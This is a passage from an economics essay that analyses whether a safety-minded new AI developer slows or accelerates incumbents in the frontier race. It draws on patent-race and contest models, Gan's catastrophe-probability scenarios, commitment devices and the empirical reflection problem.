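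The table gives more support to the idea that incumbents hold their pace once there are several of them. A first rival with a 10% success rate raises the incumbent's gain from 40 to 70, but when rivals already have a combined rate of 20%, doubling it raises the gain only from 80 to 88. AI already has several frontier developers, so each can expect a competitor to surpass its current model whether or not it replaces the model itself. Each therefore has little to lose by replacing its own products, and one more rival would barely change that.

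Gilbert says his and Newbery's result requires that the biggest spender be almost sure to win, that a patent keep everyone else out, and that the incumbent be a monopolist. AI meets few of these conditions. No patent stops a second company from training its own frontier model, so an incumbent can't shut out an entrant by training one first. But AI seems closer to Gilbert and Newbery's model than to Reinganum's in one respect. If scaling laws hold, spending more on training improves an AI model fairly reliably, so chance matters less than in Reinganum's model.

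Reinganum's result also has limits. Gilbert reports that when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, an incumbent can invest more than twice as much as a potential entrant, even if discovery is uncertain. He also describes models in which a monopolist sells both the old and new products, charging more to customers who will pay for the better one. An AI company that sells a cheap older model alongside its latest one loses less to the replacement effect than Arrow's monopolist does.

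An incumbent might also let a newcomer do the work and then buy the result. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, argued that if firms can sell their patents, entrants who are better at research than the incumbent always win the patent race. In AI, the incumbent would buy the entrant or license its technology. This could be a reason for an incumbent to give way, but only if the entrant is willing to sell, and a founder who started a company to keep AI out of careless hands probably would not be.

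### An entrant too small to fight

Gelman and Salop (1983), in *Judo Economics*, showed that an incumbent may prefer to leave a newcomer alone if the newcomer is small enough. Suppose an incumbent sells to 100 customers at a price of 10, with no costs. An entrant offers a similar product at 8 but can serve only 10 people. If the incumbent matches the price and keeps every customer, it earns 800. If it keeps its price at 10 and loses 10 customers, it earns 900.

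If the same entrant could serve 50 people, the incumbent would earn only 500 by keeping its price, so it would cut its price to 8. In general, an entrant that can serve k customers must charge less than 10 − k/10 to avoid a fight. An entrant that can serve all 100 can't avoid a fight at any price, because it would leave the incumbent with nothing. In their earlier working paper, *Judo Economics, Entrant Advantages, and the Great Airline Coupon Wars* (1982), Gelman and Salop describe the entrant as committing to both a small size and a low price.

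The commitment matters because the incumbent has to believe that the entrant will stay small. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, provided a general classification of such commitments. What a firm should do depends on whether a commitment makes it tougher or softer in later competition, and on whether its rivals answer toughness with toughness or by giving way. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page, illustrates the strategies with a company deciding how to enter a market against Sony. The slope of the rivals' reaction functions determines which column applies:

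| | Rivals do the opposite (strategic substitutes) | Rivals do the same (strategic complements) |
|---|---|---|
| **The commitment makes the firm tough** | Top dog: make it, and rivals back off | Puppy dog: avoid it, so as not to provoke rivals |
| **The commitment makes the firm soft** | Lean and hungry look: avoid it, because rivals would become tougher | Fat cat: make it, and rivals soften too |

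In AI, an entrant using a "top dog" strategy would make a huge investment in computing power to get the incumbents to slow down. This works only if speeds are strategic substitutes, meaning that each developer slows down when its rivals speed up. If speeds are strategic complements, the same investment makes the incumbents speed up, and an entrant that wants a slower race does better to stay small and slow.

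Gelman and Salop's argument concerns prices, and it carries over poorly to research. An incumbent that matches a small entrant's price loses money on every customer it would have kept anyway, so it prefers not to match. An incumbent that speeds up its research also gains an advantage over its larger rivals, so it may think the extra spending worthwhile even if the entrant is tiny. If the main goal is to reach AGI first, the number of customers an entrant serves is also a poor measure of the threat it poses. An incumbent would be reassured if the entrant were far behind, since Gilbert notes that a leader in some patent races has no reason to change its pace when new competitors are far enough behind.

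A safety-motivated entrant may be unable to keep its distance from the frontier. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. The company also wanted to study how safety methods change as models grow, and to put the latest safety research into real systems quickly. This work requires an organisation that can build and run models near the frontier.

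Building such models becomes more expensive over time. Anthropic expected computing power to grow a thousandfold over five years, or about fourfold a year. A developer that kept its computing power constant would soon be too far behind to do the research it was founded to do. To keep up, it has to raise large sums from investors or earn them from customers, and either way it becomes a bigger competitor to the incumbents.

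An entrant might try to compromise by staying close to the frontier without leading. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online forum discussion, one commenter recalls an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front, but not at the very front, "to avoid accelerating race-dynamics". This is a second-hand account of a private remark. The commenter thinks the strategy might be reasonable but doubts that Anthropic followed it, because Claude seemed to be ahead of other publicly available models at release.

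Even an entrant that sincerely meant to follow this strategy would have trouble convincing its rivals. Rivals can believe Gelman and Salop's entrant because its limited capacity prevents it from serving the whole market. A developer that stays just behind the leader by choice has the staff, chips and experience to overtake it, and its rivals have to plan for that possibility.

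## The view that incumbents follow a careful entrant

An entrant that worries about safety may hope that others will follow its example. If it works carefully and still attracts customers and staff, the incumbents might copy its precautions or even slow down along with it, which would make the whole industry more careful.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei calls this idea a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's aim as showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially" and making safety "something on which AI companies compete". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the chance of disaster depends heavily on how developers build AI. Copying good habits could therefore lower the risk even if the number of developers stayed the same.

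Amodei expects competition for staff to spread these habits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes his account in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise the practice mainly to get the job, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

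An exchange in September 2026 suggests that rivals will match a safety measure more readily than they will commit to slowing down. Amodei announced that Anthropic would give independent evaluators employee-level access to its systems. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", but he made no promise about OpenAI's own speed. Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down too, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

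Amodei himself doesn't seem to expect rivals to slow down just because Anthropic does. Anthropic adopted outside evaluators on its own, but he wants developers in democratic countries to jointly agree to limit the pace of research. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the Harris School of Public Policy, told the school that a company might want such limits because a rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

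### The same slope in both directions

A careful developer slows its rivals only if speeds are strategic complements, meaning that each developer's best speed rises and falls with its rivals' speed. The same assumption implies that a fast developer speeds its rivals up. *Against racing to AGI* also relies on this assumption, since if racing makes opponents more likely to race, holding back makes them less likely to.

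A founder therefore can't easily claim both that nothing the company does will change the pace of the race and that its restraint will slow the race. Rivals who don't speed up in response to a fast newcomer won't slow down for a careful one either, unless they are already using all the chips they can get. In that case, they can slow down but can't speed up.

Companies choose their safety practices separately from their speed, so Anthropic could consistently hold that its rivals will copy its evaluators without changing their speed. But Anthropic has to matter to other companies to influence them. Tan reports that Amodei has argued for racing to the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards, and points out that this effectively means outpacing less careful rivals. If speeds are complements, those rivals will speed up too.

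Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's approach leads others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as to adopt better practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers those practices woefully inadequate. He also notes that a company can set a good example while in second place or tied with the leader.

Sharing safety discoveries can speed up the race. In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive for all three developers, they raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept their old pace, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

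### Committing to caution

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the clearest support for the idea that rivals match a careful competitor's pace. In the model, firms slow down when a competitor convincingly commits to caution. This makes the whole race safer and can leave every firm better off, because a catastrophe would hurt them all.

A made-up example shows why the firm has to commit and can't simply slow down. Suppose two firms each earn 20 + (3 + ½r)s − ½s² − 5r, where s is the firm's own speed and r is its rival's. The firm's best speed is 3 + ½r, as on the upward line used earlier. The last term subtracts 5 for each unit of the rival's speed, perhaps because a faster rival makes a disaster more likely.

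| | Firm's speed | Rival's speed | Firm's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose freely | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Firm commits to 4, and the rival believes it | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12.5 |
| Firm slows to 4, but the rival doesn't believe it will last | 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Firm commits to 4, then breaks its word | 5.5 | 5 | 10.1 | 8.8 |

A credible commitment to slow down raises both firms' payoffs. But once the rival has slowed to 5, the firm that made the commitment does better by speeding up again, to 5.5. A rival that anticipates this will stay at 6, leaving the firm that slowed down worse off than if it had not. The rival also gains more from the commitment than the firm that makes it, so each would prefer the other to go first.

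The commitment would backfire if speeds were strategic substitutes, because the rival would speed up in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitment devices can improve welfare "in some environments".

### Making a slow pace believable

For a commitment to work, rivals must be able to see that the developer is going slowly and must expect it to keep doing so. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops developing AI can never restart, so rivals have no reason to doubt that it will stay stopped. Even then, the danger disappears only when every firm has stopped. If firms learn of a rival's decision to stop only after a delay, they play a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that the other will stop first, and this raises the risk of disaster.

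Real developers can restart whenever they like, and their pace is hard to observe. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Evaluators working inside a company could see the difference, but they would have to monitor its research pace as well as its safety practices, and the company would have to let them share their findings with its rivals.

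*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but promising that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Because the promise depends on what the company believes, a rival couldn't tell whether Anthropic had broken it. Anthropic also loosened its safety commitments in early 2026, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that one company's restraint would not help if its rivals kept advancing.

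Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". But he doesn't expect China to follow simply because others have paused. The pause would start negotiations for an international agreement. If those failed and China seemed determined to race, he would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

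A public body may be able to commit more credibly than a company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can also improve welfare in some environments. The Harris School of Public Policy describes a government-sponsored project designed to put safety ahead of speed. Such a project might offer a safer route to AGI and might lead private competitors to behave more cautiously.

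Public funding could help such a project keep to a slow pace in several ways. The project doesn't depend on sales to pay for its chips, so it can let a rival release a better product without losing its income. It has no shareholders who would profit if it won. Legislators can write its purpose into law, and its competitors would see them debate any change. It also has less reason than a company to keep its spending and plans secret.

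Governments can change their minds about caution, though, and use public money to speed up. The publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up when Celera appeared, partly because its funders could afford to. A government that sees AI as a contest between nations might want its project to win. The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". The Harris School reports that Switzerland is advancing a model similar to the cautious public project. A small country that is unlikely to lead the field might find it easier to stay cautious, but incumbents might also take less notice of its project.

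### How far rivals follow in Gan's model

Gan calculates what happens when one of three developers slows down and the other two choose their best responses. All three start with 50% of their computing power in capability research. The lowest share in the table, 0.06%, is the one that would maximise their joint payoff if all three adopted it.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if a rule held all three to the restrained share | Part of the rule's benefit achieved |
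|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

These are scenario figures from a working paper, not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 75% starting probability from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

When one developer almost stops its capability research, the other two reach the end of the takeoff period only about two months later than before. Most of the fall in risk comes from that developer's own slowdown. Gan's formulas imply that the probability of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to about 61% if the rivals had stayed at 50%. The rivals' response lowers it by only another four points, to 57%.

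The rivals respond so little because the restrained developer changes only one part of their calculation, which is how much a month saved is worth in the contest for the commercial prize. The restrained developer arrives so late that it has almost no chance of winning, so each rival's chance rises from a third to nearly a half. This lowers the value of each month saved in the contest from 2.5% of a rival's expected payoff to about 2.25%. Each rival still counts a third of the hazard from its own research and still values arriving sooner, so its hurdle for accepting another month of delay falls only from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

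With more developers, a careful one may even make its rivals speed up. When one developer slows a little, the others become more likely to win, which affects their incentive to hurry in two opposing ways. In a race with many contestants, a developer with a better chance of winning gains more from each extra month of lead. But it also already expects a larger reward, so that gain is proportionally smaller.

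Gan shows that near an equal race, rivals respond to one developer's slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each developer keeps anyway, where N is the number of developers. The threshold is 0 with two developers, 3 with three, 8 with four and 15 with five. His baseline prize is 3 times that value, so a very small slowdown by one of three developers has no effect on the others. With the same prize and four developers, a small slowdown would give the others slightly more reason to hurry, but in his calibration they are already at the maximum research share and can't speed up.

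A column in The New Indian Express describes another model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a slowdown can backfire. In one of its four scenarios, the leader pauses while the developer behind it sprints to catch up. According to the column, this changes only when the trailing developer comes to see a catastrophe as worse.

Gan's calculation also assumes that the restrained developer keeps its word. He argues that even a voluntary pledge by all three to adopt the 0.06% share would not hold. At that pace, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, far less than a self-interested developer would require to justify waiting, so each would gain by speeding up again.

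### A slow incumbent and a slow newcomer

Gan's table covers an existing developer that slows down. A careful entrant is an additional developer, so it removes no hazard by being slow.

The slowest developer in the table lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57% if it was previously racing. If it is a new entrant, it raises the probability from 53%, the figure for Gan's two-developer race, to 57%.

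When each developer's hazard is fixed instead of averaged, the newcomer raises the probability only from 56% to 57%. A slow newcomer does not make the incumbents slow down in either version.

The commitment result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also describes a firm that is already competing. Their finding about fragmentation applies as well when a private firm enters, so a careful newcomer would have to calm its rivals more than its arrival provokes them. Their result on public entry does cover a developer that is cautious from the start, but a private company would have to be equally credible to have the same effect.

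A careful newcomer could also slow the industry by taking resources from the incumbents. Suppose two firms have 50 units of resources each and put 40% into speed, for a total of 40 units. A newcomer then takes a third of the 100 units and puts only 10% of its share into speed. Even if the incumbents respond by putting 50% into speed, the total falls to about 37 because they have fewer resources. The effect is weaker if the newcomer brings its own money and chips.

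## Whether a rival's speed raises the gain from one's own

The first disagreement between the competing views is over whether speeds are strategic complements or substitutes, meaning whether an incumbent gains more or less from extra speed when a rival goes faster. Economists have worked out the answer in models of patent races and contests, but small changes in the assumptions reverse it.

### Paying for research up front

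*Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms that race to make one invention. Each firm chooses a yearly success rate h and pays the whole cost C(h) at the start. A firm with a rate of 2 would take half a year on average to make the discovery if it worked alone. The first firm to succeed gets a prize worth V at that moment, and the others get nothing.

Let a be the rivals' combined success rate and r the yearly discount rate. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−(a+h)t), and the firm then wins in the next instant, dt, with probability h dt. Discounting multiplies a prize won at time t by e^(−rt). Adding up over all dates gives an expected prize of Vh/(a + r + h). Discounting thus has the same effect as one more rival with a success rate of r. With A = a + r, the firm's payoff is

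U = Vh/(A + h) − C(h)

Before subtracting costs, a firm's marginal gain from a higher rate h is VA/(A + h)². The derivative of this gain with respect to A is V(h − A)/(A + h)³, which is positive only if h is larger than A. A faster rival therefore makes speed more valuable to a firm only if the firm's rate already exceeds its rivals' combined rate by more than r.

For a firm with a success rate of 1 and a prize of 10, an extra unit of speed is worth 0.83 when there is almost no competition (A = 0.1), because the firm will probably win anyway. The value rises to 2.5 against a rival about as fast as the firm (A = 1), then falls to 0.9 against much faster rivals (A = 9), because the firm will probably lose even with the extra speed.

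When two or more equal firms compete, the rivals' combined rate is at least as high as the firm's own, so h is always below A. Each firm then slows down if a rival speeds up. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and the cost is h². With n equal firms, a = (n − 1)h, and the best rate solves

10[(n − 1)h + 0.1]/(nh + 0.1)² = 2h

Each firm chooses a rate of about 1.12 when there are two firms and about 1.05 when there are three. The industry's average time to discovery still falls from 5.4 months to 3.8, because the third firm adds more speed than the other two lose.

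Loury's result applies when there are two or more firms. In this example, a firm with no rival would choose a rate of 0.73, so it speeds up when its first rival enters.

Firms in this model also commit their money before the race begins. The fall from 1.12 to 1.05 comes from comparing a two-firm race with a three-firm race, where firms know in advance how many will compete. If a third firm entered unexpectedly after the other two had committed their money, those two would have no decisions left to make, so their speed would not change.

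### Paying until someone succeeds

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a short reformulation of Loury's paper under the same title, changed the timing of the cost. Each firm pays C(h) per year for as long as the race lasts, and everyone stops paying when one firm succeeds. The expected length of the race, after discounting, is 1/(A + h) years, so the payoff becomes

U = [Vh − C(h)]/(A + h)

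Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives (V − C′)(A + h) = Vh − C. Dividing both sides by A + h gives

C′(h) = V − U

A firm that succeeds gains the prize, V, but gives up the expected value of staying in the race, U. It therefore increases its speed until the marginal cost of going faster equals V − U. Faster rivals lower U, which increases V − U. As long as the race is worth entering and marginal cost rises with speed, the firm responds to a faster rival by speeding up.

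With the same prize, discount rate and cost function, the condition becomes h² + 2Ah − 10A = 0. Two equal firms each choose a rate of about 3.37, and three each choose about 4.01. Adding the third firm lowers the value of being in the race from 3.27 to 1.98, so each firm gives up less by ending the race.

| Equal firms | Rate per firm, cost paid up front | Industry rate | Rate per firm, cost paid until someone succeeds | Industry rate |
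|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.23 | 3.37 | 6.73 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 3.14 | 4.01 | 12.03 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.84 | 4.29 | 17.16 |

Both models use the same cost function, but firms pay h² once in Loury's and every year in Lee and Wilde's, so the difference in level between the two halves of the table means little. The important result is the direction of change from two firms onwards.

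AI developers pay in both ways. They commit to data centres and chip orders years ahead, but pay for salaries, electricity and rented computing power as they go. Chips take a large share of spending and are ordered upfront, as in Loury's model, but a developer that loses the race to one milestone can use the same chips to pursue the next one or to serve customers. The race then costs something like rent for the months the chips were in use, which is closer to Lee and Wilde. Loury's model fits better where the money has no second use, as with a huge training run for a model that a competitor makes obsolete before release.

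### What a loser gets

In both models, only the winner earns anything. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) also has firms pay until one succeeds, but it lets the losers earn a reward by imitating the winner. More rivals lead each firm to put in more effort when patents are perfect, but may lead each firm to put in less when imitation is profitable.

Adding a reward F for each loser to the Lee and Wilde example shows why. The payoff becomes

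U = [Vh + Fa − C(h)]/(A + h)

The firm still sets C′(h) = V − U. But now the firm collects F sooner when a rival is faster, and the derivative of U with respect to a is (F − U)/(A + h). If F is larger than U, the firm is better off if a rival succeeds than if the race continues, so it slows down when a rival speeds up.

With the prize still at 10, adding a third firm raises each firm's rate from 1.79 to 2.06 if imitators get 5, but lowers it from 0.73 to 0.66 if they get 9. The effect changes sign when imitators get about 8.2, which is what a firm would expect to earn with no rivals. Entry therefore slows firms only when imitation is nearly as good as winning. Smaller payoffs to imitators still lower firms' rates, since two firms would each choose 3.37 if imitators got nothing, compared with 1.79 if they got 5.

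Gan examines an extreme form of imitation, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can then get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears. Each developer's research also advances the whole industry, so its effects on the shared danger and on everyone's arrival date shrink in the same proportion, and the developer weighs them as the whole industry would. The average share of computing power spent on research falls from 50% to 0.06%. Gan notes that real open releases are delayed, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign competitors can use the published findings. A delay of a few months would bring back part of the contest.

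AI developers copy one another, but followers probably earn much less than the leader from a new capability while the lead lasts. On these numbers, imitation would weaken the race between incumbents but would not make them slow down in response to an entrant.

### Discoveries that depend on each other

Both patent-race models assume that each firm's chance of success is independent of what the others are doing. Müller and Upmann (2026), in *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races*, drop that assumption and let firms' research efforts be more or less productive together than apart. If the efforts are substitutes, a second firm gains little by joining, so each tries to invest first. If they reinforce each other strongly enough, the advantage of going first disappears and the firms invest at the same time. Competition speeds up investment only when the efforts are substitutes.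 AI research probably has some of both, since developers learn from one another's papers but also duplicate a lot of work in private.

In both races, a firm's success rate also depends only on its current spending, so past research doesn't improve its chances. This is a serious limitation for AI, where a developer builds each model on the data, code and staff of the previous one. Gilbert, in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that include the effect of past research. In these simulations, a firm may raise or cut its spending as its rival gains experience, depending on how quickly the returns to experience diminish.

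### The Tullock contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a contest that is simpler than a race for a discovery. Each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. In Loury's race, the chance of having won by a given date has the same form, multiplied by the probability that anyone has succeeded by then. Tullock's contest leaves out dates, which makes it easier to see how a competitor's response changes with its rivals' effort.

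Let s be a developer's effort, R the combined effort of its rivals, V the prize and c the cost per unit of effort. The developer's payoff is

U = Vs/(s + R) − cs

The marginal gain is VR/(s + R)² − c. Setting it to zero gives the reaction function

s = √(VR/c) − R

When V and c both equal 1, this is √R − R. It rises from zero to a peak of 0.25 when the rivals also spend 0.25, then falls to zero when they spend 1.

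The cross-partial, V(s − R)/(s + R)³, has the same sign as s − R. Speeds are therefore complements for a developer that spends more than its rivals combined, and substitutes for one that spends less. Two equal developers each spend 0.25, which puts them at the peak of their best-response curves, where a small change in one's spending has almost no effect on the other's.

For n equal developers, rivals' combined spending is R = (n − 1)s, and solving for each developer's spending gives s = (n − 1)/n². Two developers spend 0.25 each, three spend 0.22 each and four spend 0.19 each, while total spending rises from 0.50 to 0.67 to 0.75. Each incumbent therefore spends slightly less as the field grows, but entry still raises the total.

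An entrant's conduct matters too. If a third developer keeps its effort at e, the total, T, solves 2T² − T − e = 0, and each incumbent spends (T − e)/2:

| Entrant's effort | Each incumbent's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.248 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.243 | 0.59 |
| 0.22 (same as the incumbents) | 0.222 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.81 |

A small, slow entrant barely affects the incumbents, while a huge one makes them cut their effort by more than a third. In the terms used earlier, a third developer just like the others produces a number effect of −0.028 for each incumbent. If the entrant's speed is only 0.05, the conduct effect is +0.026, which almost cancels the number effect.

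In this case, if one of three equal developers decides to be careful and cuts its effort from 0.22 to 0.10, the other two each raise theirs from 0.22 to 0.24, offsetting about a third of the cut.

The prize, V, may also change when a new developer arrives. Every developer's effort is proportional to V, so the third developer would leave the incumbents' effort at 0.25 if it raised the prize by one eighth. Any larger increase would make them speed up. An entrant whose success convinces investors that AI is worth far more could easily make the incumbents speed up, even though efforts are substitutes at any given prize.

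### When speed costs safety instead of money

The Tullock contest subtracts the cost of effort from the expected prize. If the main cost of going faster is a higher chance of a disaster that destroys everything the developer has, the cost multiplies the expected prize instead. Suppose each unit of effort adds c to the cumulative hazard. The payoff is then

U = e^(−c(s + R)) × Vs/(s + R)

A developer that maximises this payoff also maximises its logarithm, and the marginal gain in the logarithm is 1/s − 1/(s + R) − c. Its derivative with respect to R is 1/(s + R)², which is positive for all s and R, so speeds are now complements throughout.

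With c = 1 in each case, the two reaction functions are:

| Rivals' combined effort | Best reply if effort costs money | Best reply if effort adds hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.62 |

When effort raises the risk of disaster, a developer with strong rivals takes more risk to improve its odds, because its low chance of winning leaves it little to lose. Two equal developers each choose an effort of 0.50, and three each choose 0.67, so each developer speeds up as the field grows. If effort costs money instead, a developer with strong rivals spends less.

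Fudenberg and Koh use a version of this payoff in *Racing to Ruin*, with profits that depend on each firm's share of a contest. They assume that a rival's progress never lowers a firm's proportional gain from its own progress, which holds in the contest above. In their model, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does when risk is low compared with the profit from continuing. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

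Fudenberg and Koh open with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause by everyone, even if it planned to race whatever its rivals did. Evidence of complements would require asking the two men whether they would pause after seeing the others pause, while still free to continue.

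For real developers, moving faster costs money and adds risk. A rival's speed is more likely to raise the gain from their own if they worry more about a disaster that would hurt them too and less about the money.

### Gan's condition

In Gan's model, greater speed brings more risk, so the argument above suggests that speeds should be complements. But each developer also keeps a value B whether or not it wins the prize Π, and B can make speeds substitutes instead.

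The logarithm of a developer's payoff is the sum of three terms, one each for survival, discounting and the expected reward, Πp + B, where p is the developer's chance of winning. A rival's speed affects the survival term, but it doesn't change the effect of the developer's own speed on that term, and it doesn't affect the discount term at all. A rival's speed can therefore change the developer's gain from its own speed only through ln(Πp + B).

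A month's head start raises p at a rate of κp(1 − p), where κ measures how much arriving early matters. In proportion to the developer's expected reward, the gain from a month is therefore κq(p), where

q(p) = Πp(1 − p)/(Πp + B)

If a rival speeds up, p falls. Speeds are complements if q rises as p falls, and substitutes if q falls along with p. The derivative is

q′(p) = Π[B(1 − 2p) − Πp²]/(Πp + B)²

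With N equal developers, p = 1/N, so the expression in square brackets is B(1 − 2/N) − Π/N². It is negative when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), the threshold given earlier for rivals to match a small slowdown.

The table shows the gain from a month's head start, as a percentage of a developer's expected reward, for three developers with Gan's κ of 0.075. When all three are level, each has a 33% chance of winning. If one slows a little, the other two each have a 36% chance, and if one drops out, they each have a 50% chance.

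| Prize compared with the value kept anyway | Chance of winning 33% | 36% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1.25% | 1.27% | 1.25% |
| 3 times | 2.50% | 2.49% | 2.25% |
| 10 times | 3.85% | 3.76% | 3.13% |

If the prize is 10 times the value each developer keeps, restraint by one developer modestly lowers the others' gain from hurrying. If the prize is only as large as that value, a little restraint raises their gain slightly, and a complete withdrawal does not change it.

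The formula for q also shows why more developers make substitutes more likely. When a rival speeds up, a developer's chance of winning, p, drops. The numerator, p(1 − p), is largest when p is one half. With many developers, p is far below that, so the numerator falls sharply as p drops. The denominator, Πp + B, falls only slightly, because Πp is small and most of the reward is B. As a result, q falls.

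Equivalently, speeds are complements only if the prize makes up more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of everything the industry expects to earn, Π + NB. This threshold is half with three developers, two-thirds with four and three-quarters with five. Five developers of large AI models, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, in September 2026. If they were about level, the prize would have to exceed three-quarters of the industry's expected earnings before each would speed up or slow down when the others did.

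Whether that is realistic depends on what a loser keeps. Several developers already have large businesses that would survive a rival reaching the next milestone first, which suggests a sizeable B. But if the first company with AI that surpasses human scientists came to dominate the economy, B would be close to zero, and speeds would be complements regardless of the number of developers. Gan also treats B as fixed. If a faster rival reduced the business that B represents, a head start would be worth more relative to what was left, and developers would be more likely to speed up in response.

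Developers are not level in practice, and the bracket in the formula also covers that case. If the prize is k times B, a developer's cut-off is p = (√(1 + k) − 1)/k, which is one third when k = 3 and one fifth when k = 15. A developer whose chance of winning is above the cut-off responds to a small change in its rivals' speed by changing its own in the same direction, and one below the cut-off does the opposite. The same three-company race can therefore contain a leader that speeds up when an entrant does and a laggard that slows down.

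### Why rivals can seem to react when they don't

In theory, a rival's speed could raise or lower the gain from one's own, so it helps to look at how firms have behaved. Companies usually spend more on research when their rivals do, but this is weak evidence that they are reacting to each other.

Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but doesn't know how mirrors work, can't tell from the movements alone which one causes the other. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a group's behaviour influences its members or merely reflects what they were all going to do. A better chip, a published research method or a rush of investment can make every AI developer speed up at once, even if none of them is responding to a rival.

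Let s₁ and s₂ be two developers' departures from their usual speeds. Each reacts to the other with strength b, and other influences, u₁ and u₂, also move it:

- s₁ = bs₂ + u₁
- s₂ = bs₁ + u₂

Suppose the outside influences vary equally for both and have a correlation of c, so that c is 1 if the same shocks hit both developers and 0 if the shocks are unrelated. Someone who measures how much s₁ tends to change when s₂ changes by one unit will find

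[2b + (1 + b²)c]/[1 + b² + 2bc]

| True reaction, b | Correlation of outside influences, c | Apparent reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0 | 0.80 |
| −½ | 0.9 | 0.36 |

If half of what moves two developers is shared, they appear to react to each other with a strength of one half even if they ignore each other. With no shared shocks, the measurement still exaggerates a true reaction of one half, because each developer's response feeds back into the other's. If shared shocks dominate, developers that slow down when a rival speeds up can seem to speed up too.

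To measure b, an observer needs something that changes one developer's speed without directly affecting the other, such as a fire at one company's data centre. Otherwise the observer has to measure the shared shocks well enough to remove their effects from the estimate.

### Drug companies

In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tried to remove the shared shocks. They collected internal records of spending on individual research programmes from ten large pharmaceutical companies. This let them compare companies working on the same kind of drug, whereas published accounts give only a company's total research budget.

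Cockburn and Henderson found that pharmaceutical companies' investments were only weakly correlated after allowing for common responses to outside events. Racing seems likely in this industry, since a patent shuts rivals out of the same compound and companies often pursue the same diseases. But differences between the companies' abilities, the cost of changing a programme's size quickly and new scientific opportunities explained spending better than racing did. A company's research also tended to be more productive when its rivals were getting results, which suggests that companies learned from one another.

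The result is evidence against strong reactions in either direction, at least in drug research. AI developers may not behave the same way, because they publicly announce new models and large chip purchases, whereas a drug company can't easily see how much a rival spends on one programme and so has little to react to in the short run. The weak average correlation could also result from some companies speeding up while others cut back, as a hump-shaped reaction function would predict.

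### A broad sample of American companies

In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen looked for reactions across many industries, using data on American companies from 1981 to 2001. Their central problem was that one company's research can help another by producing ideas the other can use, or hurt it by producing goods that take its customers.

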